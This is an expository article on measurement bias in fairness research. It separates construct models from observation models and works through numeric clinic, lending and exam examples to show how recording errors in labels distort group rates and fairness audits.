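# Construct and observation models of measurement bias in fairness research

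## Groups, records and fairness criteria

Fairness research studies whether institutions, and the statistical models they use to make decisions, disadvantage some groups of people without good reason. In much of this work, researchers pick an outcome, such as illness, loan default or reoffending, and compare how often it occurs in each group and how well a model predicts it there. They can rarely observe the outcome itself, so they use a record of it, which a doctor, a bank or a police force usually made for some other purpose.

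In a clinic's records, diabetes may be less common in one group of patients than in another. The first group may be healthier, or its members may see a doctor less often, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. Both explanations can produce exactly the same records, so further analysis of the records can't determine which is right. The clinic needs to know because patients need fewer tests if they are healthier but more if they are underdiagnosed. To find out, it needs something from outside the records, such as a blood test for every patient or a defensible assumption about how doctors diagnose.

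Let A be a person's group. Let Y\* be the true outcome, which is 1 if the person has diabetes, diagnosed or not, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the recorded outcome, which is the 1 or 0 in the person's file. A group's true rate is the share of its members with Y\* = 1, and its recorded rate is the share with Y = 1. Becoming ill and having the illness recorded are separate processes, and either can differ between groups.

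### Features, labels and thresholds

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a person, called features (X), into a guess about an outcome. Features might include age, weight and blood pressure. To build the model, developers give a learning algorithm many past cases, each with its features and an outcome, called the label. The algorithm searches for the rule whose guesses best match the labels. In most applied work the label is Y, because nobody has Y\*, so a model that does well by this standard is good at predicting recorded outcomes.

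Most models produce a score R between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of a positive outcome. A decision threshold then converts the score into a decision Ŷ, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Where the threshold belongs depends on what mistakes cost. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, put it at 1.5 per cent for diabetes screening, since earlier medical research suggests that patients above that risk typically gain from a test. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied a lender who profits only from applicants with at least an 82 per cent chance of repaying. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

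t = c(false positive) / (c(false positive) + c(false negative)),

where c is the cost of each mistake. Equal costs give a threshold of one half. The lender's 82 per cent means that a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as turning away a good borrower. Screening at 1.5 per cent amounts to treating a missed case as roughly 66 times worse than a needless test.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the decision rule with the lowest expected cost among all rules that use the same features. It computes the exact probability P(Y = 1 ∣ X = x) for each person and returns 1 whenever that probability exceeds the threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that when there are many features, no finite dataset contains enough people of every kind to supply those probabilities. The idealisation is still useful because any problem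 that remains under optimal prediction cannot be due to poor modelling. A biased record is such a problem, since the optimal classifiers for Y and Y\* can differ, and an analyst with unlimited files alone would arrive at the one for Y.

### Three rates from one table

Suppose the clinic uses a model to flag patients for follow-up and then compares the flags with the files of 200 patients from one group.

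| | On file as ill (Y = 1) | On file as healthy (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The true positive rate is the share of recorded positives that the model flags, here 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of recorded negatives that it flags, here 20 of 160, or 12.5 per cent. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are recorded positives, here 30 of 50, or 60 per cent.

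Precision depends on how common the illness is, even when the two error rates stay fixed. Imagine a second group of 200 patients, 80 of them on file as ill, and the same true and false positive rates. The model flags 60 of the 80 and 15 of the other 120, so its precision is 60 out of 75, or 80 per cent. In general, with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and p for the recorded rate,

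precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Authors differ on which outcome counts as positive. In lending, some studies code repayment as 1 and others code default as 1, and switching between these codings turns every false positive into a false negative.

### Four fairness criteria

Researchers usually write fairness criteria as statements of independence. The notation U ⊥ V means that learning V does not change the probabilities for U. U ⊥ V ∣ W means that this holds within each group of people who share a value of W.

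| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Statement | Outcome it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (or statistical) parity | The share of people who get a positive decision | Ŷ ⊥ A | None |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate | Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y = 1 | Recorded |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y | Recorded |
| Calibration by group | The share of positive outcomes at each score | Y ⊥ A ∣ R | Recorded |

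The model satisfies equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, across the two groups of clinic patients. It fails demographic parity because it flags 25 per cent of one group and 37.5 per cent of the other.

Full calibration requires that, in every group, a share r of the people with score r have the positive outcome: P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, A = a) = r. The independence statement is slightly weaker. It requires people who score 0.3 to have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group, but that rate need not be 30 per cent. Relabelling each score with its actual rate gives full calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) stresses that calibration of a score does not carry over to decisions based on it. Suppose half of one group scores 0.6 and half 0.2, while half of another scores 0.9 and half 0.2, and every score is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5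 for both groups, precision is 60 per cent in the first and 90 per cent in the second.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they saw two problems with demographic parity. An employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as the acceptance rates match, and it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome itself. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues criticised the newer criteria too. They estimated diabetes risk for some 18,000 participants in an American health survey and found that screening everyone from a risk of 1.5 per cent would miss 1.7 per cent of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with it. Equal opportunity requires these two rates to be equal. To bring both to 0.7 per cent, a clinic would have to screen White patients from a risk of 0.9 per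 cent and Asian patients only from 2.5 per cent. It would then test some White patients unnecessarily and miss some Asian patients who need testing. Demographic parity leads to much the same thresholds.

Defenders of equal error rates reply that the criterion draws attention to who bears the burden of a model's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues add that it shifts that burden from applicants to the decision maker, who, unlike them, can pay for better data. This argument has some force for lending, but the objection to equal error rates looks stronger for screening, where one patient's test takes nothing from another. The objection depends on knowing each group's risk accurately, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could estimate because the survey had tested everyone's blood. With doctors' diagnoses alone, a recorded risk of 1.5 per cent could correspond to quite different true risks in different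 groups, and a single threshold would be much harder to justify.

The criteria also conflict with each other. If the recorded rates differ between groups and a classifier produces any false positives, equalised odds and equal predictive values (precision, and its counterpart for negative decisions) cannot both hold; *Classification* gives a short proof from the precision formula. Optimal scores satisfy calibration for any group that the features reveal, but they generally violate equalised odds. The conflict arises from the difference in p, the recorded rate, so it will appear in the files when two groups have different recorded rates, even if the illness is equally common in both.

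### Where the record enters

Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that an auditor can check without outcome labels. For this reason, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, consider it especially relevant in fields such as employment and credit, where reliable labels are hard to get. But the model being audited learned from labels, so errors in them can still affect its decisions. Ceccon and colleagues took a standard income dataset and changed 20 per cent of the women's positive labels to negative, in the training data only. On the unaltered test data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Across their datasets, corrupted labels also widened the demographic parity gap.

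The other three criteria include the record in their definitions. Hardt and colleagues defined theirs using a Y that they call the "true outcome", and warned in their conclusion that its measurement might be unreliable or biased. Anyone who applies the definitions to real files uses the recorded outcome instead. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) makes this substitution explicit by stating the standard criteria in terms of an observed decision Y and then introducing a separate, unobserved Y\*. This Y\* is the decision a person deserves, which is more contestable than whether somebody has diabetes, but the logical gap between Y and Y\* is the same.

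When labels are wrong, a measured fairness gap can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this in an experiment on segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object and accuracy is the overlap between the marked area and the labelled one. The researchers had clean labels for a set of celebrity photographs and corrupted them by controlled amounts. As the corruption level rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the accuracy gap between subgroups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points when scored against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when scored against the clean ones. An auditor with only the corrupted labels would have wrongly concluded that the gap had narrowed. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

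Calibration can mislead in the same way, and a diabetes study provides a real example of the clinic puzzle. The American survey contains both blood tests and participants' answers on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict the diagnoses from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Because the model used race or ethnicity, it could in principle be calibrated to the diagnoses within each group. The researchers compared its scores with a fuller label that counted a person as diabetic if they had either a positive blood test or a diagnosis. The scores understated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Unequal access to doctors is likely at least part of the cause, though the comparison alone cannot establish that.

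Some questions about fairness would remain even with better records. Hardt and colleagues constructed two populations with error-free outcomes. In one, the best score for predicting repayment combines group membership with the applicant's financial history, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score is the applicant's income, on which repayment directly depends. Outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both populations, so any criterion that uses only those three must hold in both or fail in both.

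### Random and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, so larger samples reduce its effect. With 200 patients, a recorded rate of 20 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way; with 20,000 patients, the margin is about half a point. Systematic error, by contrast, would remain "even in an infinitely large study", according to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority. If doctors miss a quarter of the diabetes cases in a group, they miss about that share whether the sample has 200 patients or 20,000.

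Yes-or-no records complicate this division because even purely random errors usually move a group's recorded rate away from the true rate, and a larger sample does not correct this. A thermometer can read too high or too low for the same patient, and over many readings the errors cancel. A diabetes record can err in only one direction for any given person, by missing the disease in a sick patient or recording it in a healthy one. Across a group, these errors cancel only if the number of missed cases happens to equal the number of false diagnoses.

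Comparisons between groups also depend on whether errors are equally common in each group. Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential when the people being compared are equally likely to have a wrong outcome recorded, and differential when they are not. The fairness literature calls differential misclassification label bias when the recorded outcome serves as the label and the error varies systematically with A. Label bias can arise without prejudice. Two groups can have the same doctors, who are equally careful with every patient they see, and their records can still have different error rates because one group visits less often.

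## The two models: how outcomes arise and how they are recorded

An analyst can use one probability model for how people become ill and another for how doctors record illness, and then state which model differs between groups. This is more exact than calling the data biased.

### Definitions

The construct model is the distribution

P(X\*, Y\* ∣ A),

where X\* stands for a person's true features, such as actual weight or actual income, and Y\* for the true outcome. For each group, it gives the share of members with every combination of the two. All real differences between groups belong here, whether they are just or unjust.

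The observation model is the distribution

P(X, Y ∣ X\*, Y\*, A).

The observation model gives the probability that someone with true features X\* and true outcome Y\* has recorded features X and recorded outcome Y. In the simplest case, errors in the recorded outcome depend only on the true outcome and the group A. The miss rate, P(Y = 0 ∣ Y\* = 1, A), and the false-record rate, P(Y = 1 ∣ Y\* = 0, A), then describe these errors for each group. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender who turns down 10 per cent of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and makes no other mistakes. If somebody uses the lender's decisions as a record of who can repay, the miss rate is 10 per cent in that neighbourhood and zero elsewhere, and the false-record rate is zero everywhere.

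The observation model also needs a rule for who enters the record. Let E be 1 for people who enter it and 0 for everyone else. The rule may depend on anything about a person, including the true outcome, and on earlier decisions. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) centres on this problem.

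Together these pieces determine the data that an analyst sees for group a:

P(x, y ∣ a, E = 1) = Σ P(E = 1 ∣ x, y, x\*, y\*, a) × P(x, y ∣ x\*, y\*, a) × P(x\*, y\* ∣ a) / P(E = 1 ∣ a),

where the sum runs over all true features x\* and true outcomes y\*. In words, take each kind of person in the group, multiply their share by the chance that their file would read (x, y) and by the chance that they have a file, add up the results, and divide by the share of the group with a file.

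The rule for who enters the data can create a difference between groups even when every diagnosis is correct. Suppose that 20 per cent of each of two groups have diabetes. In one group, 70 per cent of people visit the clinic, whether or not they are ill, so 20 per cent of the files show diabetes. In the other group, 90 per cent of the ill and 60 per cent of the healthy visit. Out of every 100 members, 18 ill people and 48 healthy people visit, so about 27 per cent of the files show diabetes.

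Any joint distribution of true and recorded values within a group can be written as the product of a construct model and an observation model. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and requires no further assumptions. Restricting either model does add an assumption, such as that both groups have the same miss rate. The causal claim that the true value comes first and the record follows from it is also an added assumption. It can fail over time, because a diagnosis can lead to treatment that changes the patient's later health.

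Some authors prefer equations to distributions. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes a 2023 paper with four co-authors, uses a set that reads as follows in the present notation:

Y\* = f(X\*) + error, X = g(X\*), Y = h(Y\*).

The construct model consists of the function f and the error, which describe how outcomes depend on features, and the distribution of X\* in each group. The observation model consists of the functions g and h, in which Baumann includes the selection of people. Group membership matters whenever the distribution of X\* or any of the three functions differs between groups, although it does not appear in the equations as written.

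### Construct space and observed space

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) give an early version of the split in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They start from the idea that fairness means treating similar people similarly, and ask which description of people the similarity refers to. Their construct space describes people by the features a decision maker would ideally use, with a distance that correctly reflects how alike two people are for the task. An observation process, g, maps each person to an entry in the observed space, which contains the features actually measured. The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection.

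Friedler and colleagues use the running example of a college that wants to admit students with potential. The college may regard grit, or perseverance towards a goal, as a component of potential. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college uses applicants' answers to a survey. Similarly, an IQ score stands in for intelligence, and a grade average stands in for success at school. Friedler and colleagues allow a feature measured through g to be a noisy copy of one construct, a mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some constructs may not be reflected in the data at all.

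They put the quantity the college wants to predict, such as performance at university, in the decision space. Their observation process therefore distorts features. The pair Y\* and Y adds a way to represent a wrongly recorded outcome, which their scheme does not represent separately.

Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for an observation process that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They measure this with a ratio, the group skew:

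σ = ρ_b / ρ_w.

The numerator, ρ_b, measures how much the distances between groups change from the construct space to the observed space. The distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. The denominator, ρ_w, measures how much the distances between members of the same group change, averaged over the groups. Structural bias exists when σ exceeds a chosen limit. Noise that affects everyone's test scores equally mostly raises ρ_w, whereas a test that marks down one group raises ρ_b. As an example, the paper cites research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, function differently for African-American students.

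The definition allows for real differences between the groups in the construct space, which a biased observation process may exaggerate.

The group skew σ is not always defined. Suppose a test takes exactly ten points off every member of one group. The distances inside each group stay the same, so ρ_w is zero and the ratio has no value. Friedler and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely and avoid them by moving every data point slightly at random. But a fixed penalty is about the simplest form bias can take, and σ would then depend heavily on the size of the random movements. In practice, nobody can calculate σ without access to the construct space, so Friedler and colleagues go on to assume either that the record is faithful or that the groups are alike.

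### A loan simulator with separate settings

In a simulation, the researcher generates the true values and can therefore see both the construct space and the observed space. Baumann and colleagues built a simulator with separate settings for the construct model and the observation model. Lee and colleagues applied it to loans, because real data cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In the equations below, A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, and each N is an independent random draw.

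| Model | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | R\* = N₁ − h_R × A | Actual salary |
| Construct | Q ∼ Binomial(K, p), where p = logistic(h_Q × A − a × R\*) | City zone, numbered from 0 to K |
| Construct | S\* = b × R\* − c × Q − h_Y × A + N₂ | Actual repayment score |
| Construct | Y\* = 1 if S\* > τ, otherwise 0 | Whether the borrower repays |
| Observation | R = R\* − m_R × A + N₃ | Salary on file |
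| Observation | S = S\* − m_Y × A + N₄ | Score behind the repayment record |
| Observation | Y = 1 if S > τ, otherwise 0 | Repayment on file |

The simulator first draws a random salary, then assigns a city zone using the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A low salary makes a high-numbered zone more likely, as does belonging to the disadvantaged group if h_Q is positive. A higher salary raises the repayment score, a high-numbered zone lowers it, and borrowers whose score exceeds the threshold τ repay. The constants a, b and c set the strength of these links and are unrelated to bias.

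The three h settings control what Baumann calls historical bias. They lower the disadvantaged group's actual salaries, worsen its neighbourhoods or reduce its actual repayment. The two m settings control measurement bias and change only the recorded data. When all five are zero, the groups differ only in their labels. To simulate selection, Baumann removes part of the disadvantaged group from the data and keeps the members with lower salaries.

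In his lending example, historical bias means that women really do repay less often than men, for instance because they earn less. Under measurement bias, women repay as reliably as men, but bank clerks are stricter with them about deadlines and record a delay as a failure to repay when they would overlook the same delay in a man.

Substituting the equation for S\* into the one for S gives

S = b × R\* − c × Q − (h_Y + m_Y) × A + N₂ + N₄.

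The two settings, h_Y and m_Y, affect the recorded data only through their sum. Lee and colleagues ran their simulation with values of 0, 2 and 4 for each. A run with h_Y = 4 and m_Y = 0 has the same distribution of files as a run with h_Y = 0 and m_Y = 4, so no analysis of the files could distinguish the two cases, even though the disadvantaged group repays less in the first and equally well in the second.

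The two settings for salary are easier to tell apart. Raising h_R lowers people's real income and therefore their ability to repay, while raising m_R lowers only their recorded salary. Suppose that repayment records are accurate, that the groups do not otherwise differ, and that random noise in the salary records is small. Under h_R, borrowers with the same recorded salary repay at about the same rate in both groups. Under m_R, members of the disadvantaged group repay more often than others with the same recorded salary, because they actually earn more. Accurate outcome data can therefore reveal an error in a feature, but there is no such check for an error in the outcome itself.

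The simulator is deliberately simple. Its settings shift one group's average, whereas real discrimination might also change the spread, as Baumann notes, or affect some members of the group far more than others. Researchers can use the equations to see what a given kind of bias would do, but not to tell which kind a real bank has.

### Lists of bias types

The terms "historical bias" and "measurement bias" also appear in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which gives a widely used list of six sources of harm in a machine learning project, from data collection to use.

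| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Place in the two-model split |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself is not as it should be, so even perfect data lead to unwanted results | Construct model |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some part of the population | Mostly the rule for who enters the record |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels are poor proxies, or their errors differ between groups | Observation model |
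| Aggregation bias | One predictive model serves groups in which the same features have different implications | Neither |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or performance measures do not suit the population | Neither |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | Neither |

A later version adds learning bias, in which modelling choices widen performance gaps between groups. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies that version to voice identification. It places historical, representation and measurement bias in a data generation stream, which is the only one the two-model split covers, and the other four biases in a model building stream.

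Suresh and Guttag use a story about two engineers to show why the source of a bias matters. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women, and performance improves because the original data had too few of them. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely recommends women, so he also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings that people gave to job candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

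The list of biases does not perfectly match the split between the two models. Representation bias, for example, can occur even when a sample accurately reflects the population. If a group makes up 5 per cent of both the population and the data, a model trained on the data may still have too few cases from that group to learn from.

Historical bias causes more confusion. Suresh and Guttag define it as a problem that remains under perfect measurement and sampling, which places it in the construct model. Yet in their mathematical formulation, they attribute it to the same functions as measurement bias, those that convert ideal features and labels into available ones. Adriaensen and colleagues similarly represent historical bias using unobserved "unbiased" variables, which describe a world without discrimination, where a group that employers have shut out would have had better jobs and repaid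 more loans. Such a world is legitimate to model, but here Y\* is what people actually did, so a default that results from discrimination is still a true default.

### Measurement models in the social sciences

Social scientists have long separated constructs from records, and they often break the observation model into smaller steps. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a measurement model, which links a construct to something observable, from a measurement error model, which links that observable to its recorded value. Using income to measure socioeconomic status requires both. The measurement model covers the fact that income leaves out wealth, education and occupation.

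The income figure may also be wrong, as happened in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that calculated monthly income over a rolling one-month period. According to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach cite, a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Better payroll data would correct this error, but income would remain an incomplete measure of status.

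The closest parallel to the two-model split is the structural equation model, a system of equations, usually linear, that can include unobserved variables. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a model has a structural part, which relates features to the true outcome (X → Y\*), and a measurement part, which relates the true outcome to its records (Y\* → Y). In the paper's application, Y\* is a patient's health, and the records include medical costs and the number of chronic conditions.

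Having several records of one construct helps only under further assumptions, chiefly that the records are independent of each other once health is fixed:

P(Y₁, Y₂ ∣ Y\*) = P(Y₁ ∣ Y\*) × P(Y₂ ∣ Y\*).

This would fail if, among equally healthy patients, those who visit doctors more often had both higher costs and more recorded conditions. Boeschoten and colleagues' version is also narrower than the two-model split, because it takes features as recorded and has no rule for who enters the data.

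The word "structural" can mislead people who read across these fields, because its meaning varies. In a structural equation model, the structural part belongs to the construct stage, but Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" for bias at the observation stage. Baumann mentions a third usage, in which structural bias is another name for historical bias.

### Measurement invariance and test items

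Researchers who design tests have a precise term for recording that works the same way in every group. A measure satisfies measurement invariance if people with the same true value have the same distribution of recorded values, whatever their group:

Y ⊥ A ∣ Y\*.

The condition that the record doesn't depend on group, given the truth, has the same form as equalised odds, with the record in place of the decision and the truth in place of the record. For a yes-or-no outcome, it requires that groups have equal rates of missed outcomes and equal rates of falsely recorded ones, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. Heights posted on dating websites violate this condition. Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more, so a man and a woman of the same height would tend to post different figures.

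Psychologists use the term differential item functioning when a single test question violates measurement invariance. It occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. This difference may be similar at every level of ability (uniform) or vary with ability (non-uniform). A difference in the groups' results is not enough to show differential item functioning, because the groups may differ in ability.

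Test designers cannot observe ability, so they commonly use the total test score instead. They sort students into bands by total score and compare the groups' answers to one question within each band. This method can find a question that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rest of the test is sound. But if most questions put the same group at a disadvantage, the total score does too, and students from different groups in the same band do not have equal ability.

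### Sorting an exam question and a school

Suppose that 60 of 100 students in each of two groups have a particular reading skill. An exam question tests this skill with a passage about sailing, a subject that students in one group know from home. Of the students who have the skill, 90 per cent in that group answer correctly, compared with 60 per cent in the other. Ignoring lucky guesses, the exam records 54 correct answers in the group that knows sailing and 36 in the other.

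Suppose instead that the passage is about something equally familiar to everyone, but the school has given one group fewer reading lessons, so only 40 of its students have the skill, compared with 60 in the other group. In both groups, 90 per cent of those with the skill answer correctly, so the exam again records 54 correct answers in one group and 36 in the group with fewer lessons.

The sailing passage belongs to the observation model because equally skilled students have different chances of answering correctly. Replacing it with a neutral passage would close the gap. The missing lessons belong to the construct model. The second exam satisfies measurement invariance, so changing the passage would not help, though more teaching might. As with the clinic's files, the two totals alone are not enough to choose a remedy.

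This sorting assumes that the exam is meant to measure skill on the day. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college could instead look for applicants' potential at birth, or the abilities they would have if their class backgrounds had been equal. If the construct is potential at birth, two children with the same potential can get different scores because one had fewer lessons. The school then becomes part of the observation process, along with the sailing passage. Baumann describes an extension by Hertweck and colleagues that avoids this shift by placing a potential space before the construct space. The lessons then affect the step from potential to skill, and the passage affects the step from skill to score.

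## How recording errors distort group outcomes

The exam results in the last example follow a formula that holds for any yes-or-no record. A person can have a positive outcome on file for two reasons: the true outcome is positive and somebody recorded it, or the true outcome is negative and somebody recorded it wrongly. Adding the two probabilities gives, for each group,

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-record rate.

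For the students who knew about sailing, the formula gives 60 × (1 − 0.1) = 54 per cent. It follows from the definitions alone and holds whatever the cause of the errors. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of label bias on the same relation.

With p\* for the true rate, p for the recorded rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-record rate, the formula becomes

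p = f + (1 − m − f) × p\*.

The recorded rate is f in a group where nobody is ill and 1 − m in a group where everybody is. Between these extremes, it rises in a straight line with the true rate, and any error makes the line flatter. If m + f were more than 1, ill people would be less likely than healthy people to have a diagnosis, so the examples below assume that m + f is less than 1.

### Three cases at the clinic

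Suppose that the clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

| Case | Group | True rate | Miss rate | False-record rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal diagnosis | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| | 2 | 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Unequal diagnosis and unequal illness | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| | 2 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Equal diagnosis and unequal illness | 1 | 20% | 30% | 5% | 18% |
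| | 2 | 40% | 30% | 5% | 31% |

Each group has 200 ill patients, but doctors diagnose 160 in Group 1 and only 100 in Group 2. This unequal diagnosis makes the recorded illness rates differ by six percentage points, although the true rates are equal.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients in Group 2 are ill, a rate of 25 per cent, against 20 per cent in Group 1. If doctors diagnose half of the ill patients in Group 2 and 80 per cent of those in Group 1, the recorded rates are 12.5 and 16 per cent. Group 2's true rate is 5 points higher than Group 1's, but its recorded rate is 3.5 points lower. If no healthy patients are recorded as ill, Group 2 appears healthier as long as its true rate is less than (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6 times Group 1's. Its true rate could therefore be almost 32 per cent, and a health service that allocated money by recorded illness would still send extra money to Group 1.

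Equal error rates preserve the direction of the gap but shrink it. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives

recorded gap = (1 − m − f) × true gap,

so a true gap of 20 points becomes 0.65 × 20 = 13 points. The ratio between the groups falls as well, from 2 to about 1.7. False records cause that fall. With a 30 per cent miss rate and no false records, the recorded rates would be 14 and 28 per cent, and Group 2 would still appear twice as ill.

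False diagnoses matter most when the illness is rare, because there are many healthy people to misdiagnose. Suppose 5 per cent of a group of 1,000 are ill, and the records miss 30 per cent of ill people and wrongly label 5 per cent of healthy people as ill. The records will then contain 35 correct diagnoses and about 48 false ones, for a recorded rate of 8.25 per cent. With these error rates, the recorded rate is too high when the true rate is below about 14 per cent and too low when it is above that. Estimating the true rate from the recorded one requires outside knowledge of the errors.

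The formula also applies to people who share particular features, provided that recording errors depend only on the true outcome and the group. Favier and colleagues make this assumption and acknowledge that it simplifies reality. Under unequal diagnosis, a patient's recorded risk is then 0.8 times the true risk in Group 1 and 0.5 times the true risk in Group 2. Patients are still ranked correctly within each group, but a Group 2 patient with a true risk of 40 per cent has a recorded risk of 20 per cent and ranks below a Group 1 patient with a true risk of 30 per cent and a recorded risk of 24 per cent. If the clinic screens everyone with a recorded risk above 1.5 per cent, it screens Group 1 patients whose true risk is above about 1.9 per cent, but only those Group 2 patients whose true risk is above 3 per cent.

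### Distorted evaluations

Suppose an auditor at the clinic uses the files to evaluate two predictors under unequal diagnosis. One is perfect and flags exactly the 200 ill patients in each group. The other flags exactly the patients whose files record a diagnosis.

| Predictor | Group | False positive rate in the audit | Precision in the audit | Share of ill patients it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
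| Perfect | 1 | 4.8% | 80% | 100% |
| | 2 | 11.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Copy of the files | 1 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| | 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The perfect predictor's apparent false positives are the undiagnosed patients. Group 1 has 40 of them among the 840 patients recorded as healthy, and Group 2 has 100 among 900. The auditor would conclude that the predictor flags too many healthy people in Group 2, and might recommend a higher threshold there, which would leave more patients in that group without care. The predictor that copies the files satisfies equalised odds and calibration by group, yet it misses half of the illness in Group 2. It fails only demographic parity, which the perfect predictor satisfies because the groups happen to be equally ill.

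Most predictors are neither perfect nor exact copies of the record, and how far an audit misjudges them depends on what information their predictions carry about the true outcome. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, assume that the predictions of a model trained on a noisy record are related to the true outcome only through that record. Suppose that such a model flags 80 per cent of the diagnosed and 10 per cent of the undiagnosed in both groups, and so satisfies equalised odds on the record. If 80 per cent of the ill are diagnosed in Group 1 but only 50 per cent in Group 2, the model flags 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 per cent of the ill in Group 1 and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 per cent in Group 2. Wang and colleagues call this a "false impression of fairness". They also prove that if the miss and false-record rates are the same in every group,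 equalised odds on the record guarantees equal true positive rates for the true outcome.

That guarantee depends heavily on their assumption. A model that uses blood pressure and weight may detect illness that doctors missed, and its mistakes may be unrelated to theirs. Suppose that, in the case of equal diagnosis and unequal illness, such a model flags 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy in both groups. An audit against the files would find a true positive rate of 64 per cent in Group 1 and 73 per cent in Group 2, and a false positive rate of 15 and 22 per cent. Although the model and the doctors are each equally accurate in both groups, the audit finds a difference because 40 of the 180 diagnoses in Group 1 are false, compared with 30 of the 310 in Group 2, and because more of the patients recorded as healthy in Group 2 are ill.

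Recording errors can also reverse the sign of a gap in an evaluation. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, reanalysed data on COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. They supposed that 12 percentage points of reoffending by white defendants had gone unrecorded, enough to make the true rates for Black and white defendants equal. Depending on how that hidden reoffending was split between defendants with high and low scores, the true disparity in error rates could have the opposite sign from the measured one, and no single split would equalise every error measure.

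### Equal recording with unequal miss rates

A clinic that treats everyone alike can still miss a larger share of illness in one group than in another. Suppose doctors diagnose 90 per cent of severe cases and 50 per cent of mild ones in both groups. If three quarters of the cases in Group 1 are severe and all the cases in Group 2 are mild, the doctors miss 20 per cent of the illness in Group 1 and 50 per cent in Group 2. These miss rates are the same as in the unequal diagnosis case, even though the doctors here treat both groups alike.

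Psychologists have studied this problem in tests that select people for jobs or university places. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, consider an ability that varies continuously. People above a certain level are suitable, and a test accepts anyone who scores above a pass mark. The score equals ability, on a suitable scale, plus a random error. Measurement invariance compares people of equal ability. Selection invariance instead means that the test is equally accurate for each group as a whole, by four measures:

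- sensitivity, or the true positive rate;
- specificity, the share of unsuitable people whom the test rejects;
- positive predictive value, or precision;
- negative predictive value, the share of rejected people who are unsuitable.

Borsboom and colleagues prove that a test with measurement invariance cannot have selection invariance if ability is normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread but different averages. Sensitivity and precision are higher in the group with the higher average, while specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other.

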